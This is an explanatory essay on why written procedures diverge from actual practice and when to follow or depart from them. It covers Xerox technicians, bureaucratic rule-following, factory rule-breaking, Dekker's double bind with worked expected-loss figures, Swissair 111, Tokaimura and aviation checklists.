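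In an early trial in France, the developers gave Eureka to 40 technicians and compared them with 40 similar technicians without it. After two months, the Eureka group had about 10% lower parts costs and 10% shorter average service times. Callbacks and the other measures did not differ significantly between the groups, so there was no sign that the savings came from careless repairs. However, the trial was short, the developers had an interest in the result, and groups this small could have missed a modest rise in callbacks. The trial is still reasonable evidence that noncanonical knowledge improves repairs when it has been checked and written down. It does not show that unchecked improvisation improves them, because technicians in both groups were free to improvise.

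Ten years after Orr's book appeared, researchers still debated what it was about. *Talking about Practices* (2006) treats it as a study of practices, practitioners and learning. *Studying practice*, by researchers at Lancaster and Cardiff universities, highlights the politics of how companies organise work. On that reading, the quarrel over the manual was partly about who would control the job, and a better manual would not have ended it. In *Ten Years of Talking About Machines*, Orr (2006) accepted that ethnography of technical work allows many readings, but insisted that the learning, the stories and the community all derive from the work and cannot be considered without it. If Orr is right, a company should not expect much from scheduling storytelling meetings for people who do not face the same problems.

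### What the manual would have needed

For someone who has never heard the dicorotron story, the E053 entry would need to explain at least that the code means a protective cut-out in the power supply has tripped, and that a shorted dicorotron can trip it on machines with the new XER board. It would also need to tell them to check the dicorotrons before replacing other parts, even if F066 has not appeared, because that code is intermittent. Such an entry is barely longer than a list of parts, but it gives the reason for the check, the machines it applies to and a known exception to the usual meaning of the codes.

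Eureka's tips had much the same content, under the headings of problem, cause and solution. One dealt with jams that occurred when customers loaded a certain coated paper in a certain tray. It explained that the sheets were feeding in at an angle, and advised loading the paper with the curl facing down, "contrary to what we have been taught". It suggested coating part of the paper path with antistatic fluid as a last resort, and gave the number of copies after which the fluid would wear off. It also named the technician who wrote it, so a reader with doubts could ask.

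Xerox had no formal process for adding these tips to the manual. A newcomer or an AI agent given only the manual would have missed them. Whether a language model makes good use of reasons in its instructions needs to be tested separately.

No entry can cover every fault, but an entry that gives reasons still helps when none of the listed fixes works. A technician who has only a list of parts has nothing left to try after replacing them all, but one who knows that E053 means a tripped cut-out can look for other things that might have tripped it.

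## Rules that become ends and rules nobody follows

Xerox's managers treated following the manual as good service in itself. In a 1940 essay, *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton had already explained how organisations come to do this, through a chain of causes that starts from a reasonable need.

A large organisation needs its officials to act reliably because other people plan around what they do. It therefore presses them to conform, with salaries and pensions that reward long and careful service. Merton suggested that this pressure is often stronger than the work needs, like the safety margin an engineer builds into a bridge. After years of it, officials grow attached to the rules and follow them for their own sake rather than for the purpose they served. Sociologists call this goal displacement. Such officials adapt badly to cases the rules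 weren't written for, so the discipline that makes an office efficient in general makes it inefficient in those cases.

In a later version, which the course page *Sociological Theory* reproduces, Merton introduces these faults with "trained incapacity", the economist Thorstein Veblen's term for training that becomes a handicap once conditions change. Merton's example is chickens that have learned to come for food when a bell rings, and still come when the farmer rings it to slaughter them.

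His example from government is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot of Richard Byrd's flight over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen declared that he intended to become an American citizen. Citizenship required five years' continuous residence. He then went to Antarctica with Byrd's expedition, on a ship flying the American flag. The naturalization bureau held that he had been out of the country. It would not treat the expedition's base, Little America, as American soil, because that would have meant ruling on an international question outside its powers.

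The absurd result does not prove that anyone at the bureau had become attached to the residence rule. An official who thought the rule ridiculous but had no power to make an exception might have given the same answer. An outsider could not tell these two officials apart, though the first needs to be reminded of the rule's purpose and the second needs more authority.

Merton offered no data and ended with questions for research. Melvin Kohn later surveyed about 3,100 American working men for *Bureaucratic Man* (1971) and found that those in more bureaucratic organisations were slightly more intellectually flexible and open to change. He attributed this largely to their secure jobs and more complex work. The finding is evidence against the claim that bureaucracy makes people rigid, although people who appear flexible in a survey can still be rigid at work.

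### Officials and their statistics

Peter Blau watched officials in two government agencies for *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (Blau, 1963), first published in 1955. In one, a federal agency that inspected firms, agents with a difficult case were supposed to consult only their supervisor. They consulted each other instead, because the supervisor also rated them and frequent questions could make them look incompetent. Blau thought this improved their decisions, partly because an agent could think a problem through aloud before committing to an answer.

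The other agency was a state employment office. While it judged interviewers by how many interviews they held, they had a reason to rush applicants through and little reason to spend time finding them jobs. Managers then began also counting placements and other results. Some interviewers responded by hiding vacancy notices from their colleagues so they could fill the jobs themselves. Blau compared two sections and found that the more cooperative one filled more of its vacancies.

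Blau also disagreed with Merton about why officials cling to procedure. He argued that officials who felt secure with their colleagues and superiors adapted readily, while rigid ones were mostly anxious about blame. If he was right, an organisation that punishes every departure from procedure can produce the rigid officials Merton described, even if nobody there values the rules for their own sake. However, Blau's evidence came from small groups, and he inferred their motives from observation and interviews.

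Most later research on goal displacement concerns numerical targets. *Goal setting as a motivator of unethical behavior*, by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, reports a laboratory experiment in which people made words from sets of letters and scored their own work, which the researchers could check afterwards. People who missed a set goal were more likely to cheat than people who were only asked to do their best, whether or not money was at stake. The effect was strongest among those who had only just missed.

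The same thing happens in workplaces. University of Kansas' *Study sheds light on how, why middle managers can coerce employees into deceptive practices* (2017) describes a field study of a company whose upper management watched a unit's performance figures without checking the behaviour behind them. Middle managers got their subordinates to fake the figures. Many employees raised ethical concerns, but most went along, some only to keep their jobs. *The ethical implications of altering public sector accountability models* (2018) reports that teachers and administrators in Atlanta's schools altered test results under federal and state performance policies. Bohte and Meier's *Goal displacement* (2000) points out that public agencies can count inspections or solved cases much more easily than they can measure their effect on society, which makes them especially prone to this problem.

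This is good evidence that people will sacrifice a purpose to a number. It is weaker evidence for Merton's claim about rules, because the Atlanta teachers broke rules to protect a score, whereas Merton's official follows a rule scrupulously even when doing so defeats its purpose. The idea that officials become attached to rules remains popular among people who know government well. Kelman (2010), a former head of US federal procurement policy, writes in *Federal employees shouldn't be slaves to rules* that people often become psychologically dependent on rules, which organisational theorists call "rule worship".

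### The gypsum plant

When Alvin Gouldner began studying an American gypsum mine and wallboard plant in 1948, he found almost the reverse of rule worship. *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (Gouldner, 1954) describes a plant that had been run leniently for years. According to *Wildcat strikes at the Gypsum Plant*, a University of Bergamo teaching case based on the study, workers took wallboard home for their own use and missed shifts during the harvest, and managers overlooked it.

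The plant had a no-smoking rule from its fire insurer. People smoked anyway, and managers let them. Burawoy (1982) recounts in *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology* that the plant recognised the rule only when the safety inspector visited. Gouldner used the term "mock bureaucracy" for rules that neither managers nor workers enforce or obey. Such rules usually come from higher up or outside and mean nothing locally, according to Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy*. Nobody at the plant gained from following the no-smoking rule, and ignoring it caused no conflict between managers and workers.

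By contrast, managers and workers agreed on the safety rules, and both benefited from them, since an injury hurt the worker and interrupted production. The company enforced these rules mainly through education, and people tended to attribute breaches to ignorance or carelessness. Gouldner called such rules representative.

The rule against absenteeism was punishment-centred, meaning that one side imposed it on the other. Management made it for its own benefit, treated breaches as deliberate and penalised them. The miners underground successfully resisted it. Burawoy reports that Gouldner attributed their strength to their solidarity and the danger of the work, among other things, and adds that they seem to have been paid by the group's output, which favours letting a group organise itself. Workers can impose such rules too. The union insisted that the plant advertise vacancies internally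 so that workers could bid for them, and supervisors resented the loss of control.

In 1948 the lenient manager, "Old Doug", died. His successor, Vincent Peele, brought in new rules and began to enforce the old ones. Burawoy notes that the workers went on strike only after another manager had replaced Peele, and that the strike followed broken promises, new machines and closer supervision. The University of Bergamo's case leaves out this delay and describes the workers as walking out immediately, not caring that the rules had always been on the books.

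Burawoy also doubts that the change of manager explains the change of regime. The plant had changed managers six times in 24 years, and only the last change had threatened the leniency. The company had begun installing $1.5 million of new machinery before Old Doug died, and it faced stiffer competition after the war. Burawoy's explanation is more convincing than one that depends on Peele's character. It also implies that a rule can go unenforced for years and then be enforced, with the same wording, because the market has changed.

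Smoking rules elsewhere had different histories. General Motors workers walked out in June 1942 over new policies against smoking on the job, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022). In an interview in Documenting the American South's *Standing up to the boss earns benefits for factory workers*, the knitter Roy Lee Auton recalls an assistant superintendent catching him with a cigarette after the Second World War. The man had orders to fire anyone he caught but walked away, and within two weeks the mill had put a chair and an ashtray at every machine. Allegra Lab's *Smoking Discouraged* reports that many smokers at the United Nations ignore a non-binding ban that officials enforce unevenly.

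### The forbidden tap

Breaking a mock rule may do little harm, but a rule that many people break can still have a purpose. *Crime and Punishment in the Factory* (Bensman and Gerver, 1963) describes an aircraft factory that banned the tap, a hard steel screw that cuts threads. When two parts were slightly out of line and a bolt would not go into its nut, a mechanic could use a tap to cut a new thread so that the bolt went in. But this hid the misalignment and weakened the nut's grip, so the bolt could work loose as the aircraft vibrated.

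The factory could dismiss a worker just for having a tap, but at least half of the workers in a position to use one had one. Foremen, who had to meet production targets, taught newcomers how to use it discreetly, and the factory's own inspectors often avoided seeing it. Everyone hid it from the Air Force's inspectors. The ban still had some effect, because workers were supposed to save the tap for difficult cases, and those who used it carelessly or openly got into trouble.

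Bensman and Gerver concluded that rule-breakers do not necessarily reject their organisation's aims. People in an organisation pursue several ends at once, and a foreman who tolerated the tap was putting the production schedule ahead of workmanship. This explains the practice well but does not make it safe, because the mechanics could not tell from a bolt that held on the assembly line whether it would hold in the air.

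This kind of cooperation can be hard for managers to see. Karlsson (2012) describes an American machine shop where workers on piece rates were convinced they could not earn a good wage by following management's instructions. They found other methods with help from inspectors, time-checkers, stockmen and the men who set up the machines, and hid most of this from managers, who thought they had more control than they did.

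### Rules that help workers

Workers do not resent all rules. *Combing One's Hair* describes a factory with rules against loitering on the stairs and using the wrong toilets. Workers there saw rule-breaking as a sign of independence, but they accepted a ban on combing hair because loose hairs could spoil the product.

Adler and Borys (1996), in *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, tried to explain such differences. Earlier studies of formalisation, the extent of an organisation's written rules and procedures, had contradicted each other. Rousseau (1978) studied an electronics firm and a radio station, and found that more formalisation went with more stress and absence and less job satisfaction. Organ and Greene (1981) found that formalisation reduced alienation on balance among technical professionals, because it clarified what was expected of them. Adler and Borys argued that researchers had measured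 the number of rules but neglected their kind. They distinguished coercive rules, which are meant to extract effort and compliance, from enabling rules, which help people master their work.

"Two Types of Bureaucracy: Enabling and Coercive" lists four features of an enabling procedure. Workers can repair the process themselves when it breaks down, they can see the reason for each step, they can see how their task fits into the wider system, and they have some flexibility in how they follow the procedure. Xerox's decision trees did not show technicians the reason for each step.

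In one of their cases, a company certified to the ISO 9000 quality standard, engineers wrote procedures without explaining the reasons for them, and workers had to sign the procedures like contracts. Covert workarounds were common. In another, a California car plant called NUMMI that used Toyota's methods, workers and supervisors timed the work themselves and wrote down the best method in great detail. If someone departed from that method, the plant took this as a sign that either the worker needed training or the method needed revising.

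NUMMI's procedures were strict and detailed, so the case is hard to reconcile with the view that more rules must mean more rigidity. But the two cases illustrate the theory without testing it. Most of the studies that Adler and Borys review measured how employees felt about their work, which is a poor guide to how well they would have handled someone like Balchen. Burawoy's doubts about Gouldner's representative rules apply here too. Workers and managers can easily agree about safety but are less likely to agree about what counts as a fair day's work.

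### What the wording does not reveal

Suppose a factory's handbook uses similar wording to ban smoking in the building, starting a machine without its guard, and using a thread-cutting tap. The guard rule is a live rule because everyone obeys it, while the smoking ban is a mock rule that nobody follows. Managers tolerate taps until there is an accident, and then they discipline the mechanic for breaking the ban.

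A newcomer who has only the handbook may obey every rule, and will then report smokers to a manager who smokes and hold up the line over misaligned parts that the schedule assumes somebody will tap into place. The newcomer will use the machine guard correctly but won't know that this rule matters far more than the smoking rule, and so may relax the wrong one in a rush. A newcomer who has heard that nobody follows the handbook is in more danger, because they may leave the guard off.

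Asking one experienced person would not always settle the matter, because people interpret regulation differently depending on their position, expertise and autonomy. Gray and Silbey found this when they compared safety practices at several sites in *Governing Inside the Organization*. A foreman and an Air Force inspector would have given different accounts of the tap.

An AI agent that runs a process from the handbook alone and enforces every rule will revive lapsed rules, as Peele did. Peele, however, could see that the rules had lapsed, and the agent cannot. Merton's explanation does not transfer directly, since an agent has no pension to protect, although training that penalised every departure from the rules might produce similar behaviour. Giving the agent records of which rules people break would help only in part. The records might show that mechanics used taps constantly and that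 the factory rarely dismissed anyone for it. From that, an agent could easily conclude, wrongly, that the ban on taps was as empty as the ban on smoking.

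## When to keep to a procedure and when to depart from it

Xerox's technicians and the mechanics who used the forbidden tap both thought they knew better than the rule. The technicians often fixed copiers that could not be fixed by following the manual, but the mechanics may have sent out aircraft with loose bolts. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, examines what an organisation should want from people in this position, and begins with two opposed models of what a procedure is.

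In the rule-following model, a procedure is the best thought-out way to do a job and therefore the safest. Using it takes little thought, since people just carry out the steps that match the situation. Safety results from people following procedures, so an organisation that wants to be safer should teach its procedures and make sure staff follow them.

The skill model takes up Suchman's idea that a procedure is a resource for action, and adds that safety comes from people judging well when and how to adapt it. Dekker's example is the checklist that airline pilots run before landing. Fixed logic could trigger most of its items, such as lowering the landing gear. Yet in 2003 no airliner had fully automated the list, because approaches differ in their timing, workload and priorities.

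### The evidence against simple compliance

The rule-following model has some support. Lautman and Gallimore (1987), in a study for an aircraft manufacturer, found that pilots deviating from basic procedure was a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker objects that studying only accidents reveals little about whether such departures are dangerous. If crews departed from procedure on 90% of all flights, investigators would find a departure before about 90% of crashes, even if departures were harmless. He adds that departures are about as common before safe outcomes as before accidents, but gives no rates. His objection weakens the evidence that departures are dangerous, but it doesn't show that they are safe.

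In Peter Mascini's study of a coke factory, the reasons workers gave for breaking rules cast doubt on the usual assumption that the rules were good and the rule-breakers wrong. Mascini thinks a disaster inquiry would probably have missed this, because investigators who know how badly things ended find it hard to judge the workers' conduct fairly.

Dekker next considers scarce resources. An aircraft mechanic may have half an hour to deal with several faults before the next flight, without the right tool and far from base. When the mechanic signs off the work, supervisors take the signature to mean that he or she followed the procedures, while the mechanic takes it to mean that the job got done despite the shortages.

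Some dangerous work also goes well with few written procedures. Rochlin and colleagues (1987) found that crews on naval aircraft carriers learned to handle new, heavier aircraft at sea with little of the process written down, and carriers have a remarkable safety record. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) disputes how far the conclusions of this research apply to other complex, high-risk systems. One reason for caution is that carrier crews repeat the same operations constantly and so soon find out when an unwritten habit is bad, while people facing a rare emergency have no such practice.

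Finally, Dekker argues that following a procedure can kill people. His two examples, an airliner fire and a forest fire, are the most dramatic part of his case, but both are weaker than they look.

### The double bind as a calculation

When the result is bad, others blame people for being inflexible if they stuck to a procedure despite signs that it did not fit, and for breaking the rules if they adapted it without full knowledge. Dekker, following Woods and Shattuck (2000), calls this a double bind. An AI agent working from a written policy can also fail to adapt or attempt an adaptation that fails.

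Dekker gives no formula, but the choice has a simple structure. Let p be the probability that the procedure does not fit the situation. Let L1 be the loss from following it when it does not fit, and L2 the loss from departing needlessly when it does. Suppose for now that the right choice costs nothing. Following then has an expected loss of p × L1, and departing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L2. Departing is better when the first is larger, which is when

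p > L2 / (L1 + L2).

If L1 is 9 and L2 is 1, the threshold is 0.1, so a worker should depart from the procedure once the chance of a misfit exceeds 10%. Close to that threshold, about nine departures in ten will turn out to be needless. A manager reviewing them afterwards would see mostly pointless rule-breaking, although each decision was right when the worker made it. If L1 is 1 and L2 is 9, the threshold is 0.9, and a worker should follow the procedure unless the chance of a misfit exceeds 90%.

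Pressure to comply changes the threshold people use, but not how well they can tell a misfit from an ordinary case. Suppose operators face 1,000 situations and the procedure does not fit 100 of them. A strong warning sign appears in 50 of these misfits and 10 of the other 900 situations, and a weak sign appears in 30 misfits and 120 others. A weak sign therefore means a 20% chance of a misfit, which is enough to justify departing from the procedure if L1 is 9 and L2 is 1. Now suppose better instruments or training improve the signs, so that strong ones appear in 80 misfits and 10 other situations, and weak ones in 10 misfits and 40 others.

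| What operators do | Failures to adapt | Needless departures | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depart on any sign | 20 | 130 | 310 |
| Under pressure, depart only on a strong sign | 50 | 10 | 460 |
| Depart on any sign, with better information | 10 | 50 | 140 |

Pressure to follow the procedure prevents 120 needless departures but causes 30 more failures to adapt, which is a bad trade in this example. Better information reduces both errors. Dekker adds that people under pressure wait for more evidence before they adapt, and an emergency may not leave them time. Pressure can still be right when needless departures do more harm. If each needless departure counted as a loss of 9 and each failure to adapt as a loss of 1, pressure would cut the total loss from 1,190 to 140.

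The calculation so far assumes that a necessary departure always works. If the departure still leaves a loss of L3, the threshold becomes L2 / (L1 − L3 + L2). With L3 at 5, the threshold doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, so people who adapt badly should depart from the procedure less often. Training can lower L3. Dekker mentions Goteman's (2001) idea of "controlled shedding", in which an airline works out in advance which tasks its pilots should drop first when overloaded, and trains them to do so. But he admits that researchers knew little about how to teach people to adapt well.

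### Swissair 111

Swissair Flight 111 left New York for Geneva on 2 September 1998 with 229 people on board. Dekker relies on a 1999 *Wall Street Journal* article by William Carley for events in the cockpit. After the pilots noticed a burning smell and then smoke, the co-pilot wanted to descend rapidly and dump fuel early, so that the aircraft would not be too heavy to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on going through the smoke checklists and put off deciding about the fuel. The fire spread and the aircraft crashed into the sea off Nova Scotia, killing everyone on board.

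Dekker presents the crash as a case of rote rule-following that no longer fit what was happening. He does not conclude that the captain's attachment to procedure caused the deaths, and he stresses that the crew did not know how badly damaged the aircraft was.

However, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* concludes that from any point after the first smell, a landing would have taken longer than the fire allowed. The pilots noticed the smell at 01:10:38 UTC and radioed for a diversion at 01:14:15. Investigators calculated the fastest possible emergency descent to Halifax from 01:14:18, assuming an undamaged aircraft. That aircraft would have crossed the start of the runway at 01:26:17 and needed about 35 seconds more to land and stop. On the real aircraft, the autopilot disconnected at 01:24:09, other systems failed in quick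 succession, and the flight recorders stopped at 01:25:41 as fire came through the cockpit ceiling.

There is also little evidence that the crew followed a checklist rigidly. The pilots believed the smoke came from the air conditioning, and the checklist for that did not call for an immediate landing. The recorders show no completed item from that checklist, although they would not have captured the first one. The first recorded step from the checklist for smoke of unknown origin came about 13 minutes after the smell. Meanwhile, the crew were preparing to land at night at an unfamiliar airport, with the charts out of reach and a meal service under way. The board concluded that they had no procedure or training directing them to search aggressively for the source of the smoke and hurry their preparations, which is a different problem from following an unsuitable procedure too rigidly.

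Dekker could not have known these findings, because the journal accepted his paper in January 2003 and the board announced its report on 27 March, according to *Swissair 111*, an article from the American pilots' union, ALPA. But given the findings, the crash is not evidence that adapting would have been safer. In the calculation, L3 equalled L1, because the aircraft was lost whatever the pilots chose. The case still illustrates the double bind as the pilots experienced it, since they had to choose without knowing that neither option would save the aircraft.

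It also suggests that an airline can reduce the difficulty by analysing past incidents beforehand and writing the conclusions into the procedure, which no crew can do in a smoky cockpit. Boeing's analysis of smoke, fire and overheating incidents on the MD-11 and the related DC-10 attributed 51% to electrical causes and 21% to air conditioning. In 15 fires that ended in a crash, the board found that the crash came between 5 and 35 minutes after the first symptom. That sample leaves out fires that crews survived, so it shows how fast a bad fire can develop but not how often smoke is a sign of one. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report*, a short summary, lists revised checklists and new guidance on smoke among the changes that followed the accident.

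### Mann Gulch and Tokaimura

Dekker's forest fire is the 1949 Mann Gulch fire in Montana, which killed 13 firefighters. He cites Karl Weick's 1993 study for the claim that those who died were the ones who obeyed the organisation's rule to carry their tools everywhere. But in Weick's account, the foreman had ordered the men to drop their tools as they ran, so anyone who kept them was disobeying him. The foreman then lit a fire in the grass ahead and told the men to lie down with him in the burnt patch. None of them did, and he survived. The men had seconds to decide whether lighting a fire in front of them was a clever adaptation or a mad one, and nothing in their training helped them to tell.

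The 1999 accident at Tokaimura, Japan, is a clear case of an adaptation that failed. Workers at JCO's nuclear fuel plant were preparing a solution of enriched uranium. If enough of it collects in a compact shape, a self-sustaining nuclear reaction (criticality) begins. The plant had a mixing column whose tall, narrow shape let enough neutrons escape to prevent this. Some years earlier, the company had begun to dissolve the uranium in steel buckets to save time, and had added this to its manual without the regulator's approval. On 30 September the workers also skipped the column and poured the solution into a wide tank. The tank's limit was 2.4 kg of uranium, but it held about 16 kg when the reaction began. Two of the three workers died from the radiation.

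To someone who did not understand criticality, the tank was just an easier place to mix a liquid. The workers could see no sign that the next bucket would be fatal. By contrast, a copier technician who tries the wrong repair finds out within minutes and can try another.

### How departures become normal

JCO's final shortcut started from an earlier one that the company had come to treat as its ordinary method. Two studies of American disasters describe how this happens.

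Scott Snook (2000) studied how US fighter jets shot down two US Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. He uses the term "practical drift" for the slow movement from written rules towards habits that work locally. People write rules for the worst case, when different units depend closely on each other. On most days the units depend on each other less, so the rules seem excessive and each unit adjusts them to suit its own work. The adjustments cause no trouble until a day when the units do depend closely on each other. The helicopters and the fighters were on different radio frequencies, which had not mattered on earlier flights. Afterwards, headquarters sent out new rules several inches thick to "absolutely guarantee" that such a shooting would never happen again. If Snook is right about the cause, units will start to drift from rules like these too.

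Diane Vaughan (1996) studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had found damage to rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, they and their managers accepted a little more damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each step is small and starts from the last accepted practice, so the people involved believe they are complying with the standard even as they move away from it.

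A good record is weak evidence that a shortcut is safe. A shortcut that causes a disaster once in 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of causing none in its first 100. By then, newcomers will have learned the shortcut as the way to do the job.

This is a serious problem for the skill model. Practical drift and useful expertise both grow when people adjust a rule, see that nothing bad happens and teach the adjustment to others. Dekker recognises this and describes both processes in the same paper. He recommends that organisations monitor the gap between procedure and practice and find out why it exists, which at least gives someone outside the group a chance to notice a dangerous habit.

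Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found much the same division as Dekker. One tradition regards rules as fixed limits that experts impose from above, and violations as bad behaviour to suppress. The other regards rules as local and changing, and competence as largely the ability to adapt them. Hale and Borys try to draw lessons from both, and in a companion paper they propose that organisations make monitoring and revising rules central to managing them. A worker with a better method could then get the rule changed openly, after others had checked the method.

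### The dispute over Safety-II

The skill model became part of a larger programme. Hollnagel distinguished Safety-I, which aims for as few things as possible to go wrong, from Safety-II, which aims for as many as possible to go right. Under Safety-I, as he describes it, organisations react to accidents and treat variation in human performance as harmful. Safety-II, the approach of resilience engineering, treats variation as inevitable and often useful.

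In *Safety III* (2020), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. They look for hazards, meaning states of a system that can lead to a loss, and try to design them out or control them before an accident happens.

A later version about healthcare, Leveson's *Safety-III*, also disputes the idea that more things going right means fewer going wrong. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota more often while releasing more toxic waste. She also argues that people who learn only from success become overconfident, because a run without accidents changes how they see the risk but not the risk itself. The arithmetic of rare disasters supports her on this point. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) is another critique of Safety-II, published the same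 year.

Hollnagel's position was already milder than the one Leveson attacks. According to a Flight Safety Foundation article, he regards Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary and does not suggest that Safety-I practices are holding back progress. This addresses the worry that he would discard hazard analysis, but not the complaint that he misdescribes it.

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) restate the case for variation, arguing that breaking the rules can be safer than following them in non-standard situations because nobody has written a script for those. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software that pilots had never heard of forced the nose down in two fatal accidents. The example supports Leveson's position equally well, since the obvious remedy was to remove the hazard from the design rather than rely on pilots to improvise around it.

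The Surfing Complexity blog post *safe by design* (2020) frames the disagreement as one about adaptation. Leveson thinks depending on people to adapt is dangerous, while resilience engineers think it is unavoidable. Both can be right, and Leveson also wants systems that let people be flexible and handle unexpected events, as long as variation in what they do cannot easily become hazardous. The remaining dispute is about how many hazards designers can foresee, and whether a safety department should put additional time into hazard analysis or into watching ordinary work.

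### When to enforce and when to support adaptation

Safety staff have to decide when to keep to a procedure and when to depart from it. In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods, Dekker and colleagues (2020) distinguish centralised control, which aligns work with a plan, from guided adaptability, which helps people adjust safely when the plan does not fit. They accept that Safety-I gave practitioners a clear idea of what to do each day and that Safety-II had not. But they also report no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve their organisations' safety, so the established approach is also unproven.

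*Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations* (Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar, 2026) describes a study of fourteen operators at a petrochemical company, who wore cameras on their hard hats while filling rail cars and trucks with chemicals. Three coders compared 1,422 steps with the written procedures and found departures in 32.9% of the steps, most often a change of order. The operators completed every task successfully.

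The researchers sorted the departures into three kinds, based on discussions with experts and interviews with four other operators. Routine adaptations are the way everyone does the job, efficiency adaptations save time, and safety adaptations add checks that the procedure does not require. One operator inspected the bottom of a rail car before starting to fill it, because a broken hatch could let dirt or water into the product. The researchers recommend procedures that fix the order of steps only where the order matters and leave the rest to the operator. They suggest that if several workers independently make the same change, the procedure probably has a practical problem.

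The recommendation is sensible, but the study cannot show that the departures were safe. Even with no accidents in about 468 departures, the true accident rate could be as high as roughly one in 150, which is too high for any chemical plant. The categories also depend on how people explain what they do. JCO's staff could have sincerely described mixing uranium in buckets as routine.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) draws on failures at NASA and Boeing to argue that safety staff need to be independent of the managers responsible for production. At NASA, safety engineers reported to managers who were under pressure to launch. The paper recommends that organisations answer safety objections in writing, let staff escalate them outside that chain of command, and run anonymous, no-fault reporting systems. An organisation would also learn from these reports about departures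 from procedure that its staff would otherwise hide.

The cases support strict enforcement where a rule guards against a danger that workers cannot see and may meet only once, as at Tokaimura. Where workers see the result of a change quickly and can undo it, as in most copier repairs, an organisation loses little by letting them adapt and can learn from what they do. The choice is harder in emergencies such as Swissair 111, where the danger is hidden and following the usual routine may also be fatal. An organisation can prepare for some of these emergencies by deciding in advance which signs should trigger a different procedure, and by giving someone the legal authority to break the rules when no procedure fits.

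## Checklists in aviation and surgery

Unlike most procedures, a checklist only reminds trained people of a few steps they already know, so that they don't skip one when they are tired, rushed or interrupted. Experience gives little protection against such slips. The steps also change little from day to day, so fewer situations arise that the writer didn't foresee. For these reasons, the case for following a written procedure is strongest for checklists.

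*Cockpit Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1993) describes two American airliners that crashed just after take-off in the late 1980s because the crews had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. Any airline pilot knows that these must be extended for take-off. The automatic warning systems failed on both aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, named misuse of the checklist as a probable cause of both crashes.

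When Wiener testified about the first crash, he knew of no research on how to design a checklist. He and Degani then watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one large airline, without telling the crews what the study was about. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and searched three databases of accidents and incidents. Their study shows how pilots misuse checklists but not how often, because they did not set out to produce statistics.

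### Two ways to use a list

In the "read and do" method, one person reads out a step, someone carries it out, and they move on to the next. In the "do and confirm" method, the crew set up the aircraft from memory, then stop and use the list to check each item. Most airlines used "do and confirm" for normal flights.

Do and confirm gives the crew two chances to get each item right. If a pilot forgets a setting on one flight in 1,000, and a proper check catches nine out of ten such mistakes, the mistake goes uncaught on one flight in 10,000. With read and do, a pilot who skips a line after an interruption has no second check to catch the mistake.

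A checklist gives the crew a second chance to catch a mistake only if someone looks at the item being checked. On some night flights, Degani and Wiener saw pilots take out the checklist card but leave the light off and recite the items from memory. Others just touched the card. Some crews called out several items at once, then answered them all together. During busy phases such as the approach to landing, the pilot flying often gave the correct answer immediately without checking the control.

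The cockpit recorder on one of the crashed airliners, Delta Flight 1141, captured the same habit. One crew member called "flaps" and another replied "fifteen, fifteen, green light" in less than a second, which left little time to look at the lever, the dial and the light. Expectation, as well as laziness, can explain why pilots miss a wrong setting. Many pilots told Degani and Wiener that they had at some time looked straight at a wrong setting and seen the right one because they expected to see it.

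### Length, order, timing and wording

Some older aircraft had as many as 76 items to check before starting the engines. Pilots complained of skipping items in long lists. Crews also tended to save time on these lists by setting each item as they read it, instead of setting the items first and then using the list to confirm them. Degani and Wiener recommend splitting a long list into shorter ones for each stage of the flight and grouping the items by system.

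They suggest ordering the items by cockpit layout, so that the eyes and hands move along a regular path and a gap is easier to notice. They also want the most critical items near the beginning, because interruptions become more likely as a list goes on. Where the two rules conflict, critical items should usually come first. Pilots call a few of these "killer items" because omitting one can cause a crash by itself. These may deserve a second check if a change of runway could alter the setting, but repeating too many items would make crews take all of them less seriously.

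People also need a suitable pause in their work to run a checklist. Several airlines had crews run the take-off checklist on the runway or just before entering it, while listening to air traffic control and watching for other aircraft. Degani and Wiener advise checking critical items earlier, when there is still time to correct a mistake. In a 1983 incident, a first officer was working through the climb checklist alone when the captain's orders and a radio call interrupted him. He apparently left the centre tank's fuel pumps off. Both engines later stopped at 35,000 feet, although that tank still held plenty of fuel, and the crew restarted them at 12,000 feet.

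The reply to a checklist item should give the actual value, such as "altimeters, 30.10", because people can easily say "checked" or "set" without looking. Pointing at or touching the control also helps, as does having the second pilot look up from the card. The last item should be an announcement that the list is complete, so that nobody wrongly assumes this after a distraction.

These rules are sensible inferences from observation and from research on memory and attention. Degani and Wiener did not test whether crews with redesigned lists made fewer mistakes. Accidents are too rare for a single airline to learn much by comparing two lists, but complications occur in hospitals every week, so most of the measurements come from medicine.

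### Catheters and operations

Intensive care patients often need a thin tube, called a catheter, in a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes work with more than 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, to get staff to follow five existing recommendations. Muder's *Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections* lists them: wash hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin, and remove catheters the patient no longer needs.

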